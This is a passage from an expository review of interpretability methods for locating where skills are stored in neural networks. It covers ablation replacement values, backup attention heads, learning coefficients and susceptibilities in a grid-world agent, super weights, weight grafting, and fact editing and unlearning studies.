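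Dixit and colleagues stress that Shapley values measure what a unit contributes but not how it does so. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the brake by examining the activity and connections around the parts they had identified with Shapley values.

### What replaces a silenced unit

Every lesion replaces the missing signal with some value. Many experimenters use zero, as Meyes and colleagues did in their control tasks. Ghorbani and Zou use the removed filter's average output, for much the same reason that Dai and colleagues held a memory layer's hidden state at its average.

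Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacements on one scale. Suppose a unit outputs a in one situation and a′ in a contrasting one. Let m be the midpoint between them. Replacing the output a with the value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of +1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two situations, and −1 swaps the signal for the opposite one.

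In an invented example, a unit in a reaching robot outputs 4 when the target is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, so the midpoint is 2.5. Replacing the output with zero gives a dose of −1.67 for a target on the left, which is more than a complete reversal, and +1.67 for a target on the right, which exaggerates the correct signal. The rest of the network receives a strong "right" signal in both cases, so the robot may miss every target on the left and still reach those on the right. Replacing the output with 2.5 instead removes the information about direction.

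*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares zero and average values as replacements in models that score the answers of other language models. Average values gave more variable results, so the study uses zero. The more stable results don't show that zero is neutral, because a replacement can distort the signal in the same way every time.

### Backups and counterweights

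Other parts of a network can compensate for a lesion even when all the weights are frozen, because the lesion changes the signals they receive. Lesioning parts in pairs can reveal this compensation. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that removing two units together from a digit classifier did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, as expected from the toy network with A and B.

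Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined a known case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model has to name Mary, not John, as the person John gives a drink to. Three *attention heads*, components that move information between words, help produce the right name. The model's preference for the right name has a score of 2.57. Removing all three heads changes that score by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

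Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant part under any method that examines each part separately in the intact network. Their method measures how much more damage removing a part does once the main heads are gone. Given a random backup head and a random other head, it ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. When they removed the main heads and held the heads their method had selected at their normal outputs, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply, which shows that the model was relying on a change in those heads' outputs.

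Ahmad and colleagues disagree that such parts wait in reserve. They gave four language models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They then changed that signal gradually and measured how much 81 other parts contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

E(λ) = c + γλ,

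where c and γ are constants for each part. In 52 of these parts, γ was negative. These *counterweights* reduce their opposition as the main signal weakens, and some begin to support the verdict. An experimenter who compares the model only before and after a lesion would see parts that seem to come to the rescue, although they have responded to the main signal in the same way all along.

The formula is consistent with both accounts. If c and γ cancel at λ = 1, the part contributes nothing in the intact network and looks dormant, but at λ = 0 it contributes c, which is positive if γ is negative. The straight line held only for doses between −1 and 1, and the researchers chose the 81 parts for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not apply elsewhere.

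An agent can also compensate for damage by responding to later observations, which a model answering a single question cannot do. If a lesion makes a robot lean too far left, the next observation shows the lean, and the undamaged part of the policy may correct it. The return can then stay high without any backup unit. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could feed the damaged network recorded observations from the intact agent. If the network still chooses nearly the same actions, other units are making up for the loss. If its actions change but it still performs well in the live task, the correction comes through the environment.

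### From 19 neurons to large policies

Testing a single small network is enough to show that one-at-a-time lesions sometimes mislead, but not how often. One connection makes up 2% of the evolved Space Invaders network but only about 0.0006% of the Humanoid network, where cutting one is much less likely to make the agent freeze. The evolved network also played poorly, which left plenty of room for a lesion to improve its score. Gradient training might have shrunk the harmful connection instead of offsetting it with others.

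Some of the same effects occur in larger trained networks. Lesions raised the return in two of the control tasks that Meyes and colleagues tested, and removing one Mixtral expert raised accuracy. GPT-2 small has backups that single lesions do not reveal, so redundancy is a practical concern in large networks. There is less evidence that a second lesion can restore a trained policy. The experiments on the wire-loop robot and the control tasks silenced one group at a time, so they could not have detected this effect.

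A limited test of removing units in pairs of groups would be feasible on a Humanoid policy. Dividing its 512 hidden units into 32 groups of 16 gives 496 pairs of groups. Running 100 episodes for each pair would take 49,600 episodes, about half as many as Lehman and colleagues used for one policy at one noise size. The test could reveal groups that compensate for each other's loss, or a group whose removal reverses the damage from removing another. It would miss a unit that restrains another unit in the same group, because silencing the group would remove both, just as removing neuron 0 also removed its self-connection.

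## Measuring a layer's role from small random changes

A reset or a lesion removes everything a part of the network has learned. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI research organisation, use a gentler method. They draw thousands of altered copies of the trained weights, and the probability of drawing a given copy depends on its return.

The method works with *regret*, the return a policy loses compared with the best possible policy: G(θ) = J_max − J(θ). The probability of drawing a copy θ is proportional to

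exp(−nβ · G(θ)) · exp(−(κ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖²),

where θ* is the trained setting of the weights. The number nβ sets how strongly regret counts against a copy, and κ sets how strongly distance from θ* does. With nβ = 1,000, a copy with 0.01 more regret is about 22,000 times less likely than another copy at the same distance. The copies therefore spread out along flat directions and stay close to θ* along steep ones, while ordinary noise spreads equally in all directions. The sampling algorithm takes thousands of small steps, each of which combines a move that lowers regret, a pull back towards θ* and some random noise.

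### How quickly a valley narrows

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes a solution by how far the weights can vary around it while staying nearly as good. Suppose a policy has a single weight w and regret w². Its regret is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2). If the regret is w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^(1/4). The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the *local learning coefficients* of the two solutions. At ε = 0.0001 the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second range is ten times as wide. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that it takes less precision to specify weights that are nearly as good.

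With many weights, a minimum is measured by volume instead of width. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Each direction with ordinary curvature adds 1/2 to λ, and completely flat directions add nothing. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) confirms this count for the simplest cases in a small network.

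The coefficient can distinguish policies that ordinary noise cannot. The two invented landscapes have the same Hessian trace, but one is curved equally in all 167,000 directions and the other is steep in only 100. Their coefficients are 83,500 and 50, respectively. Lau and colleagues also prove that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables, such as rescaling a ReLU unit.

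Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a realistic network. The usual estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (⟨G⟩ − G(θ*)),

where ⟨G⟩ is the average regret of the sampled copies. For the one-weight valleys, without the pull towards θ*, the average regret is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, which gives 1/2 and 1/4 as it should. The estimate is therefore a measure of sensitivity, namely the average loss of return under one particular kind of noise, multiplied by a constant. It also loses some of the protection against rescaling, because the pull towards θ* depends on ordinary distance between weights.

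### One layer and one starting state at a time

To get a coefficient for one layer, the experimenter samples only that layer's weights and holds all others at their trained values. Like single lesions, this method can miss harm that occurs only when several parts change together. For example, one landscape that Lau and colleagues use has height w₁²w₂⁴ and a coefficient of 1/4 at the point where both weights are zero. Each weight has a coefficient of 0 on its own, because the height rises from that point only if both weights change.

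Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, added a second measure, the *susceptibility*, for language models. In reinforcement learning, it describes how a layer's average regret under sampling would respond if one starting state became slightly more common. The experimenter doesn't have to sample again for every starting state, because a covariance gives the answer:

χ_C(s) = −Cov[G(θ) − G(θ*), G_s(θ) − G(θ)].

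Here C is the layer, and G_s is the regret when every episode starts in state s. The first quantity is how much worse a copy with an altered layer C performs overall. The second is how much worse that copy performs from s than from the usual mix of starting states. The susceptibility is positive if more episodes starting in s would raise the layer's coefficient at the scale of the sampling, and negative if they would lower it.

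The formula used in practice differs slightly from an ordinary covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. In the product of averages, the experimenter averages G_s − G over copies in which the *whole network* varies, not just layer C. A starting state from which the agent copes well with noise in the whole network will therefore tend to get a low susceptibility in every layer.

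### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, applied the coefficient to a small navigation task. A mouse moves up, down, left or right on an open 11-by-11 grid until it reaches a piece of cheese or runs out of time. It earns a return of 0.98^(T−1) for reaching the cheese in T steps, and nothing if it runs out of time. In their main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Because the environment has only 14,520 possible states and no chance events, the researchers could calculate any policy's regret exactly.

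In most runs, training the network with REINFORCE produced three phases. In phase 1 the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. In phase 2 it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that is on a shortest path. In phase 3 it takes a shortest path to the cheese from anywhere. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the coefficient jumped. Over 25 runs, the mean estimates of the coefficient for the three phases were 28, 126 and 329.

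These numbers are far below 98,722, the coefficient an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum would have in as many dimensions as the network has weights (197,444). The averages for the three phases don't lie on a straight line, so the coefficient is not just regret on another scale. Larger weights don't explain the jumps either, because the length of the whole weight vector rose steadily during training, and only from about 70 to 77.

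The researchers had predicted this pattern from a theory of Bayesian learning. An ideal Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n · G + λ · log n.

With little experience, the second term can outweigh the first, so that a simple policy is preferred to a better but more complex one. The preference switches when n/log n equals the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in regret. If the coefficients differ by 98, as the mean coefficients for the first two phases do, and the regrets differ by 0.1 (an invented figure), the switch happens at about 9,000 episodes.

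### Which layers responded to which starts

In the follow-up study, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) compared six components of the same network: three convolutional blocks (9,728, 41,632 and 46,240 weights), two fully connected layers (33,024 and 65,792) and a policy head (1,028). They sorted the starting states by where the mouse is relative to the cheese. The table gives the results for ten runs, with the average standard deviation of the susceptibilities in the last column.

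| Stage | Most responsive components | Starting positions that stand out | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Last two layers | Mouse to the right of the cheese, below it, or both | 0.00035 |
| Phase 2 | Convolutional blocks | The same | 0.0031 |
| Start of phase 3 | Convolutional blocks | All the others, in a separate cluster with high values | 0.0119 |
| End of phase 3 | Convolutional blocks | The two clusters begin to merge | 0.0022 |

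It makes sense that different layers respond to noise after phase 1. A mouse that ignores the cheese doesn't need to see it, so noise in the convolutional blocks does no harm until phase 2. Layer size doesn't explain the pattern, since the second fully connected layer has a third of the weights but contributes little after phase 1, while the first convolutional block has only 5% and is among the most responsive.

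The starting positions that stood out in the first two phases were those from which moving up and left could lead to the cheese. The one exception was in phase 1, where some starts in the left column also stood out when the cheese was just to the right of the top-left corner, as did the mirror-image starts in the top row. When the researchers removed these starts from training, only 67% of runs reached phase 3, compared with 91% normally and 89% when they removed similar starts at the opposite corner. These starts may matter because a phase 1 mouse in the left column climbs to the corner and ends up next to the cheese, so a single stray step to the right earns a reward.

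Elliott and colleagues suggest that early in phase 3 the network combines a simple procedure left over from phase 2, which handles the starts the mouse had already mastered, with a more complex one for the rest. The evidence for this is mixed. In another setting, some runs skipped phase 2, and their susceptibilities at the end of training differed from those of the runs that had gone through it. But the difference was not significant when the researchers compared all runs 6,000 updates after each entered phase 3.

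The clusters may have a simpler explanation in how the susceptibility is estimated. At the start of phase 3, a single pattern across the starting states typically accounted for about 95% of the variation in all six components. We would expect this if the second part of the formula dominates, because it multiplies each layer's own sensitivity by how well the agent copes from a given start when the whole network is noisy, which is the same for every layer. In 30 runs, the directions with low susceptibility were mostly those from which noisy copies had the least regret (a rank correlation of 0.87). The clusters may therefore show which starts are fragile but give little evidence about which layer deals with them.

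### Sensitivity that falls while the policy stays the same

The most important result about where competence is stored is that the coefficient kept falling late in training, after a run had entered phase 3, even though regret hardly changed. The table compares the first and last checkpoints of phase 3 for three training settings. It also shows the Hessian trace, which determines the average loss under small random noise.

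| Episodes with the cheese in a random cell | Runs in which the coefficient fell | Median ratio, end to start | Runs in which the trace fell | Median ratio, end to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 of 30 | 0.52 | 16 of 30 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 29 of 30 | 0.36 | 19 of 30 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 28 of 28 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 | 0.43 |

In the 60% setting, the typical agent's estimated sensitivity fell by almost two thirds, although it was no better at finding cheese. Earlier comparisons, such as the one between humanoids trained with different methods, matched policies only by their return. Here the network and training run are the same and the behaviour is nearly the same, but the sensitivity still changes.

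The spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold on average over the same period. This evidence is only partly independent of the coefficient, because both are calculated from the same increases in regret. The Hessian trace is more independent and gives a weaker result. An ordinary test with small random noise would have shown a modest decline in many of the 50% and 60% runs and none in others. When the researchers recalculated the trace for 20 of the 60% runs with the cheese always in a random cell, it fell in only six.

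Elliott and colleagues conclude that training keeps simplifying how the network represents a policy after the policy is finished. Training may instead only widen the gap between the best move's score and the other moves' scores, so that the same weight noise changes fewer moves. The mouse may also have changed its preference among equally short routes, since the phase 3 test accepts any of them.

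In a second example from the first study, the researchers measured the coefficient again using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The policies of phases 2 and 3 perform equally well in these episodes, but the estimate often jumped when a run passed from one phase to the other. Learning to find cheese elsewhere had apparently changed how the network handled a task it could already do. These estimates varied much more than the others, both within and between runs.

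### A check by steering

To test whether the susceptibilities reflect something real inside the network, Elliott and colleagues used *activation steering*, which changes the signals in a network instead of its weights. They recorded a layer's outputs with the cheese on one side of the mouse, then with it mirrored to the other side. They added larger and larger multiples of the difference to the layer's outputs until the mouse no longer preferred to move towards the cheese. The smallest multiple that did this is the steering threshold.

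The researchers first did this with agents that had trained with the cheese in a random cell every time. No direction is special in that task, but in 79% of runs one or two of the four straight directions had clearly lower susceptibilities than the diagonal ones. Which direction stood out varied from run to run and depended mainly on the network's initial weights. When the researchers repeated two of the runs from the same initial weights with different random episodes, the same direction stood out each time. Equally good agents can therefore have different patterns of sensitivity because they started from different weights.

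The directions that stood out were harder to steer. In the second fully connected layer, their threshold was 0.076 higher on average, and it was higher in 76% of the 79 runs with usable measurements. The third convolutional block and the first fully connected layer gave similar results. The second convolutional block showed no clear difference, and the first showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

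By the end of training, the two methods disagreed. The same strict test found directions that stood out in only 2 of 97 runs, compared with 80 of 101 early in phase 3. But the directions that had stood out earlier were still harder to steer, and the average difference in threshold had grown to 0.127. In the 50% setting, starts to the right of the cheese or below it were harder to steer even in runs where their susceptibilities had not stood out. So the network still handled some directions differently after its susceptibilities had become nearly uniform, and if the late decline is a simplification, it did not remove this internal difference.

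Baker and colleagues had also found little agreement between methods in a language model with 3 million weights. In all four training runs, the susceptibilities they measured separated the attention heads that continue repeated sequences from the other heads. But for individual words, the susceptibilities barely correlated with the damage from deleting a head. A part's response to small changes is evidently a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

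### Sampler settings and theory

The estimates depend on how the sampler is set up. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the samples must cover the valley without reaching neighbouring ones. Elliott and colleagues describe three other problems. If the sampler follows the slope too strongly, it finds better policies than the trained one and in effect continues the training. If it stays too close to θ*, noise hides the differences in regret. If it moves too far away, most copies perform like an arbitrary policy, and further damage no longer shows because regret has an upper limit.

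The last problem may already have affected the results. The researchers used nβ = 1,000, so a coefficient of 329 means the average copy had lost 0.329 of return in a task where no episode can earn more than 1. In one run, the estimate at the start of phase 3 was 475, a loss of nearly half a point. Small changes to individual weights therefore had a large combined effect. Elliott and colleagues chose their settings to give well-behaved coefficients, and did not systematically test whether the susceptibility clusters persist under other settings. Baker and colleagues call the effect of these settings on susceptibilities "poorly understood".

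There is also no proof that the sampler draws copies with the right probabilities. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the existing guarantees rest on assumptions that fail for landscapes with flat valleys of this kind. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU or tanh step, and whose coefficients are known exactly. The type that Elliott and colleagues use was the most accurate, though a policy network on a regret landscape could behave differently. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes another way to measure the volume around a network. It needs far fewer samples and does not use the pull towards θ*, which the paper calls ad hoc.

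The theory behind the coefficient describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which compares all possible settings of the weights. Gradient training follows a single path through those settings, and nobody has worked out exactly how the two are related. The main theorem also requires that no episode can earn more than the best average return from its starting state. This holds in environments without chance events, such as the mouse's grid, but fails in most tasks that involve chance. The claim that the coefficient determines which policy training will find depends on this theory, but the late fall in sensitivity is a measurement and does not depend on it.

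Both studies use the same small grid, where regret can be calculated exactly. Even so, the sampling for the susceptibility study took about 9,000 hours of GPU time, three times as long as training all the agents. Researchers have estimated susceptibilities for a language model with 1.4 billion weights, but each sampled copy of that model only has to process some text. A Humanoid policy is about the same size as the mouse's network, but measuring the average return of each sampled copy would take many episodes of simulated walking.

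## Whether sensitivity shows where competence is stored

Suppose noise in a walking policy's second layer lowers its return by 4,000 points, while noise in the first layer lowers it by 400. It is tempting to conclude that the second layer holds the ability to walk. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Damage to region R lowers the return more than damage elsewhere.
2. The two amounts of damage were equal.
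3. The drop in return reflects lost ability.
4. R held what the agent lost, and did not merely pass it on.

The requirement of equal damage is hard to meet, because rescaling a ReLU network can reverse the ranking of its layers by sensitivity without changing the policy's actions. Noise proportional to each weight's magnitude deals with that problem, but the other three premises need separate arguments.

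### Damage here and damage elsewhere

Damaging regions one at a time can give a misleading ranking of their importance. If two regions can each do the same job, damaging either one alone may do little harm, so a less important third region may rank first. Interactions can also mislead. In the evolved Space Invaders network, cutting a neuron's self-connection alone did more harm than removing the whole neuron.

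Experimenters can partly answer this objection by damaging regions in pairs or larger groups. The ranking from single lesions still describes how sensitive the intact network is to damage in each region. But a low rank doesn't show that a region lacks the skill, because the region may store a spare copy of it.

The effect of damage also depends on how far training has progressed. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied small language models learning the task in which John gives Mary a drink and the model must name Mary. Early in training, the models prefer the wrong name, John. The researchers replaced the internal signal at the second mention of John with random numbers of the same overall size. In an early version of a 160-million-weight model, this raised the average score for preferring Mary from −0.75 to +0.17. In the fully trained version, the same replacement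 lowered the score from 3.79 to −0.34.

### A broken output scale

A large drop in return may reflect an unforgiving task, in which one misstep ends the episode. It can also come from damage to a part of the policy that contains no knowledge of the task.

Suppose the last step of a Humanoid policy multiplies all 17 torques by a number c to convert them into the units the simulator expects. The robot walks when c is 1. It goes limp when c is 0, and every torque is reversed when c is −1. Either change ruins every episode, so a test that damages one weight at a time would rank c among the most sensitive weights. But c contains no information about walking. The same value would suit a policy that makes the same body crawl or dance, and when c is changed, the earlier layers still compute the right relative torques at the right times.

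A defender of the inference could reply that a limp robot really cannot walk. By the definition of competence as return above the untrained level, it has lost everything. That is correct, but it only shows that the agent *needs* c. The ease of repair shows how little was lost. Trying 20 values of c for 100 episodes each would take 2,000 episodes and would get the robot walking again. If an experimenter instead kept c and randomised all the other weights, the network would have to learn to walk from scratch. (Retraining time is a rougher guide for whole layers, since much of it may go into collecting good experience again.)

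Some language models contain *super weights*, individual weights whose removal severely damages the model's performance. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few of these weights to zero in the model OLMo-1B. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. Its accuracy on a four-choice test fell from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

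In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose even more, by a factor of about 4,400, but accuracy fell only from 73% to 61%. The test counts whichever of four fixed answers the model gives the highest probability as its choice. The model still chose correctly on most questions, even though it had become very bad at predicting ordinary text. Someone who measured only perplexity would have concluded that it had lost almost all its ability.

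The researchers then tried to improve the models by training super weights alone. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B, accuracy rose to 64%. The weights whose deletion did the most damage were therefore poor choices for training. This doesn't prove that they store nothing, because training may disturb them enough to cause the same kind of collapse as deleting them. In five other models, deleting the largest weights had no measurable effect, so not all models have super weights where one would look for them.

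### Held in a region or passing through it

The premise that R held the skill is the hardest to defend, because any region that carries signals from the observation to the action can ruin performance when it fails, whether or not it stores the skill.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed that sensitivity can be a badly misleading guide to where competence is stored, using a machine that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the processor of an early Atari console, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 or so stopped only one game when disabled.

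These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding of "Donkey Kong transistors" "grossly misleading". The game is a list of instructions that the processor reads from memory, so it is not stored in the transistors where the lesions seemed to locate it.

Unlike a processor, a trained policy doesn't read its skill from a separate memory, so whatever it learned must be somewhere in the network. But the network may contain parts that many skills use, and a lesion there would be just as misleading. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the processor could be made to repeat a single operation. For a robot, the equivalent would be to test small parts of the task, such as standing still or turning left, rather than measure the return from a whole walk.

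A lesion is weak evidence because both explanations predict the same result. Suppose destroying R would ruin the return with a probability of 95% if R holds the skill, and 90% if R only relays signals. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, a ruined return raises the probability of storage only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose that some other test would succeed half the time if R holds the skill, but only 2% of the time if it doesn't. A success would raise the probability to 96%. (All these figures are invented.)

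Copying weights from a trained network into an untrained one can provide a test of this kind. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) replaced weights rather than the signals inside a network. They point out that replacing a signal also erases everything that earlier layers had put into it, so the experimenter can't tell whether the damaged part was adding information or passing it along.

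Researchers trained four language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran the original models, but switched to the newly trained weights at chosen words. Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the last word before the answer nearly matched the trained models' performance. Using them everywhere else gave almost none of that performance. For some models and sentences, using them at one of the two points was enough, so the models had two ways to recall the facts.

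Nief and colleagues also separated knowledge of the facts from knowledge of how to answer. They trained another version of the model on the same kinds of sentences, but without the tested facts. For the model to answer correctly, the attention components at the last word could come from this version, but the feed-forward components there in the final layers had to come from the version that had learned the facts. A lesion to either kind of component could have produced the same wrong answer.

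A part of a network can even contribute a great deal without having learned anything. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* describes a recurrent network in which only the output layer was trained and the hidden units kept their original weights. One hidden unit's activity barely fluctuated, yet it had a large effect on the output because of how the network transformed its signal afterwards. Silencing this unit would have done considerable damage, even though training had not changed its weights.

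### A skill in the wiring

Damage tests usually change the weights of existing connections. They don't test the choice of which units to connect, where a skill can also be stored.

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for networks that could do a task without training their weights. They started with very small networks and gave every connection in a network the same weight. They measured the return at six values of this shared weight, from −2 to 2, and kept the networks that did well on average, favoring simpler ones. They then altered these by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing the function a unit applies, and repeated the process.

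The table compares the best networks from this search with standard ones on three tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving a car around a track. The figures are average returns over 100 trials.

| Task and network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
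| Pole, standard | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking, searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking, standard | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving, searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving, standard | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

We can put these returns on the competence scale, with a standard network with separate random weights at 0 and a fully trained one at 1. With one random shared weight, the searched networks then score 0.55, 0.38 and 0.46. With the best shared weight, they score between 0.70 and 0.82, although the search has left only a single number to tune. Much of the ability must therefore be in the wiring and the functions of the units. (In the driving task, a separate network that had already learned to compress the images did some of the work.)

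In the first column, however, where each connection got its own random weight, the searched networks lost most of their advantage. Gaier and Ha explain that the size of the weights matters little, but their consistency matters a lot, especially whether they have the same sign. Independent noise large enough to flip many signs would therefore ruin such a network, and an experimenter might conclude that the weights held the skill. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would often leave the network working.

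A missing connection is the same as a weight of zero, so wiring can be described as another set of weights, as it usually is for pruned networks. But noise applied only to existing connections leaves those zeros unchanged, so the damage test can't show how much the policy depends on those connections being absent.

### Finding a fact and changing it

We might expect the region that stores something to be the best place to change it. Research on language models has tested this thoroughly, because people want to correct or remove particular facts in them.

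In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where a fact appears to be stored with where it can be edited, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, recalls correctly. To locate a fact, they used *causal tracing*. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original signals in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. To edit the fact, they used ROME, a method that changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

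Tracing results did not predict where editing worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME works at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Choice of layer then explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and the tracing results still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

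Tracing shows where a model carries a fact while it answers, which can differ from where an edit can override the answer. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" does not conclude that tracing is wrong, and suggests that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a stronger reason to doubt claims of localisation. Earlier researchers had found 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, where a small shift in the signals made a language model more truthful. The same kind of shift at random heads did little, which seemed to confirm the location. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible change at each set of heads. Changes at 16 random heads were often as effective as changes at the 16 chosen ones, and both worked about as well as training across the whole model. They also tested 24 random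 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough alone.

The original contrast came from a poor editing method that happened to suit the chosen heads. So if retraining one layer of a policy makes the robot walk again, that layer can supply the missing skill, but it may not have supplied it before.

A more recent experiment gives more support to the idea that location matters. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) decided in advance where a model would store certain facts. They took profiles of fictional people from an existing dataset, with email addresses, phone numbers and other details, and divided them into six groups. They let each group's details change only a random 5% of the eligible weights. They could then check methods for making a model forget against these known locations.

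The best existing method suppressed the email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights, but it hardly targeted those weights. If we compare a weight that stored the addresses with one that didn't, the existing method had changed the first more only 51.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The informed method scored 91.5%, as expected, since it could edit only the correct weights.

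Boglioni and colleagues then trained the edited models on other people's details and asked for the deleted ones again. Models edited with the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, although the best ordinary method did equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers. Edits almost anywhere in a model can apparently override an answer, but erasing the underlying information may require editing the place where it is stored. The experiment doesn't show that models normally keep facts in such well-defined places, and the researchers say that they may not.

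### Four meanings of "stored"

Some of the disagreement arises because "R stores the skill" can mean four different things. Each needs its own test.

| Meaning | Test | Supporting result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs R | Lesion R | The skill disappears | R may only relay signals |
| R is enough to supply the skill | Transplant R's weights into a network without the skill | The skill appears | The new network must be able to use R |
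| R serves this skill and not others | Lesion R and a second region, and test two skills | Each lesion removes a different skill | A general-purpose part may matter in only one of the tests |
| Training changed R in a way that matters | Return R to its earlier weights | The skill disappears | Other layers may have adapted to the change |

The output scale c passes the first test, fails the second and third, and passes the fourth only if training changed it. The pattern is different for the memory layer in the robot arms that Dai's group trained. Many of those agents needed a working memory, but resetting the layer to its initial weights did little harm.

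Transplanting weights from one network into another is a fair test only if the two share a common origin. Otherwise their units may be in a different order, and the transplanted weights would receive the wrong signals. Dahiya and Blondin met this condition by using an early and a late version of the same model. They took the attention head that did most to suppress the wrong name at the end of training and copied its final weights into the early version. In three models of different sizes, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would have brought. One attention head was enough for a good share of the skill, even though the rest of the network was only partly trained.

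Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, transplanted larger regions. They compared six models before and after training in reasoning and identified the span of neighbouring layers whose signals had shifted most relative to the rest of the network. They then copied all the weights in that span into a related model trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by an average of 3.2, 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points. Copying spans of the same width that didn't overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy.

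The weights had not changed most in these spans. The typical correlation between the shift in a layer's signals and the change in its weights was −0.014. When Lee and colleagues instead transplanted the layers with the largest weight changes, the results were worse in all 18 comparisons, so the size of a layer's change was again a poor guide to its contribution. The transplants also only modestly improved models that could already do mathematics, so they do not show that the span holds mathematical ability.

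In neuroscience, a *double dissociation* is a result in which each of two lesions impairs a different skill and spares the other. This rules out the possibility that one skill is simply easier to disrupt. But the microprocessor would show one too, since removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders. Fakhar and Hilgetag also note that the method damages only one region at a time, so it can miss what happens when both are damaged.

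Testing on more tasks helps show whether a component serves only one task, especially if the new tasks share some operations with the old. If disabling the supposed Donkey Kong transistor also stops a fourth game, the label is wrong. The skills must also be measurable separately. The lesions to the virtual rodent seemed to separate jumping from aiming, but a rodent that can't jump can't show whether it can still aim, so only half of the dissociation is clear.

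Reversion returns a region to its earlier weights, which removes what training added there and leaves everything else. It works best when the boundaries of the change match those of the region. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* links much of the gain in reasoning to the strongest pattern of change, but that pattern may have no such boundaries, because it can involve every weight in a matrix a little. Reverting half of the weights would then remove part of the pattern without showing where the competence is stored.

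### When several tests agree

Localisation is still possible even though each test can fail on its own. The tests have different weaknesses, so passing all four is strong evidence that a region stores the skill. A relay might pass the lesion test, but it would probably fail the transplant test. If a region could be edited to produce the skill but didn't normally produce it, lesioning that region would do little damage to the skill.

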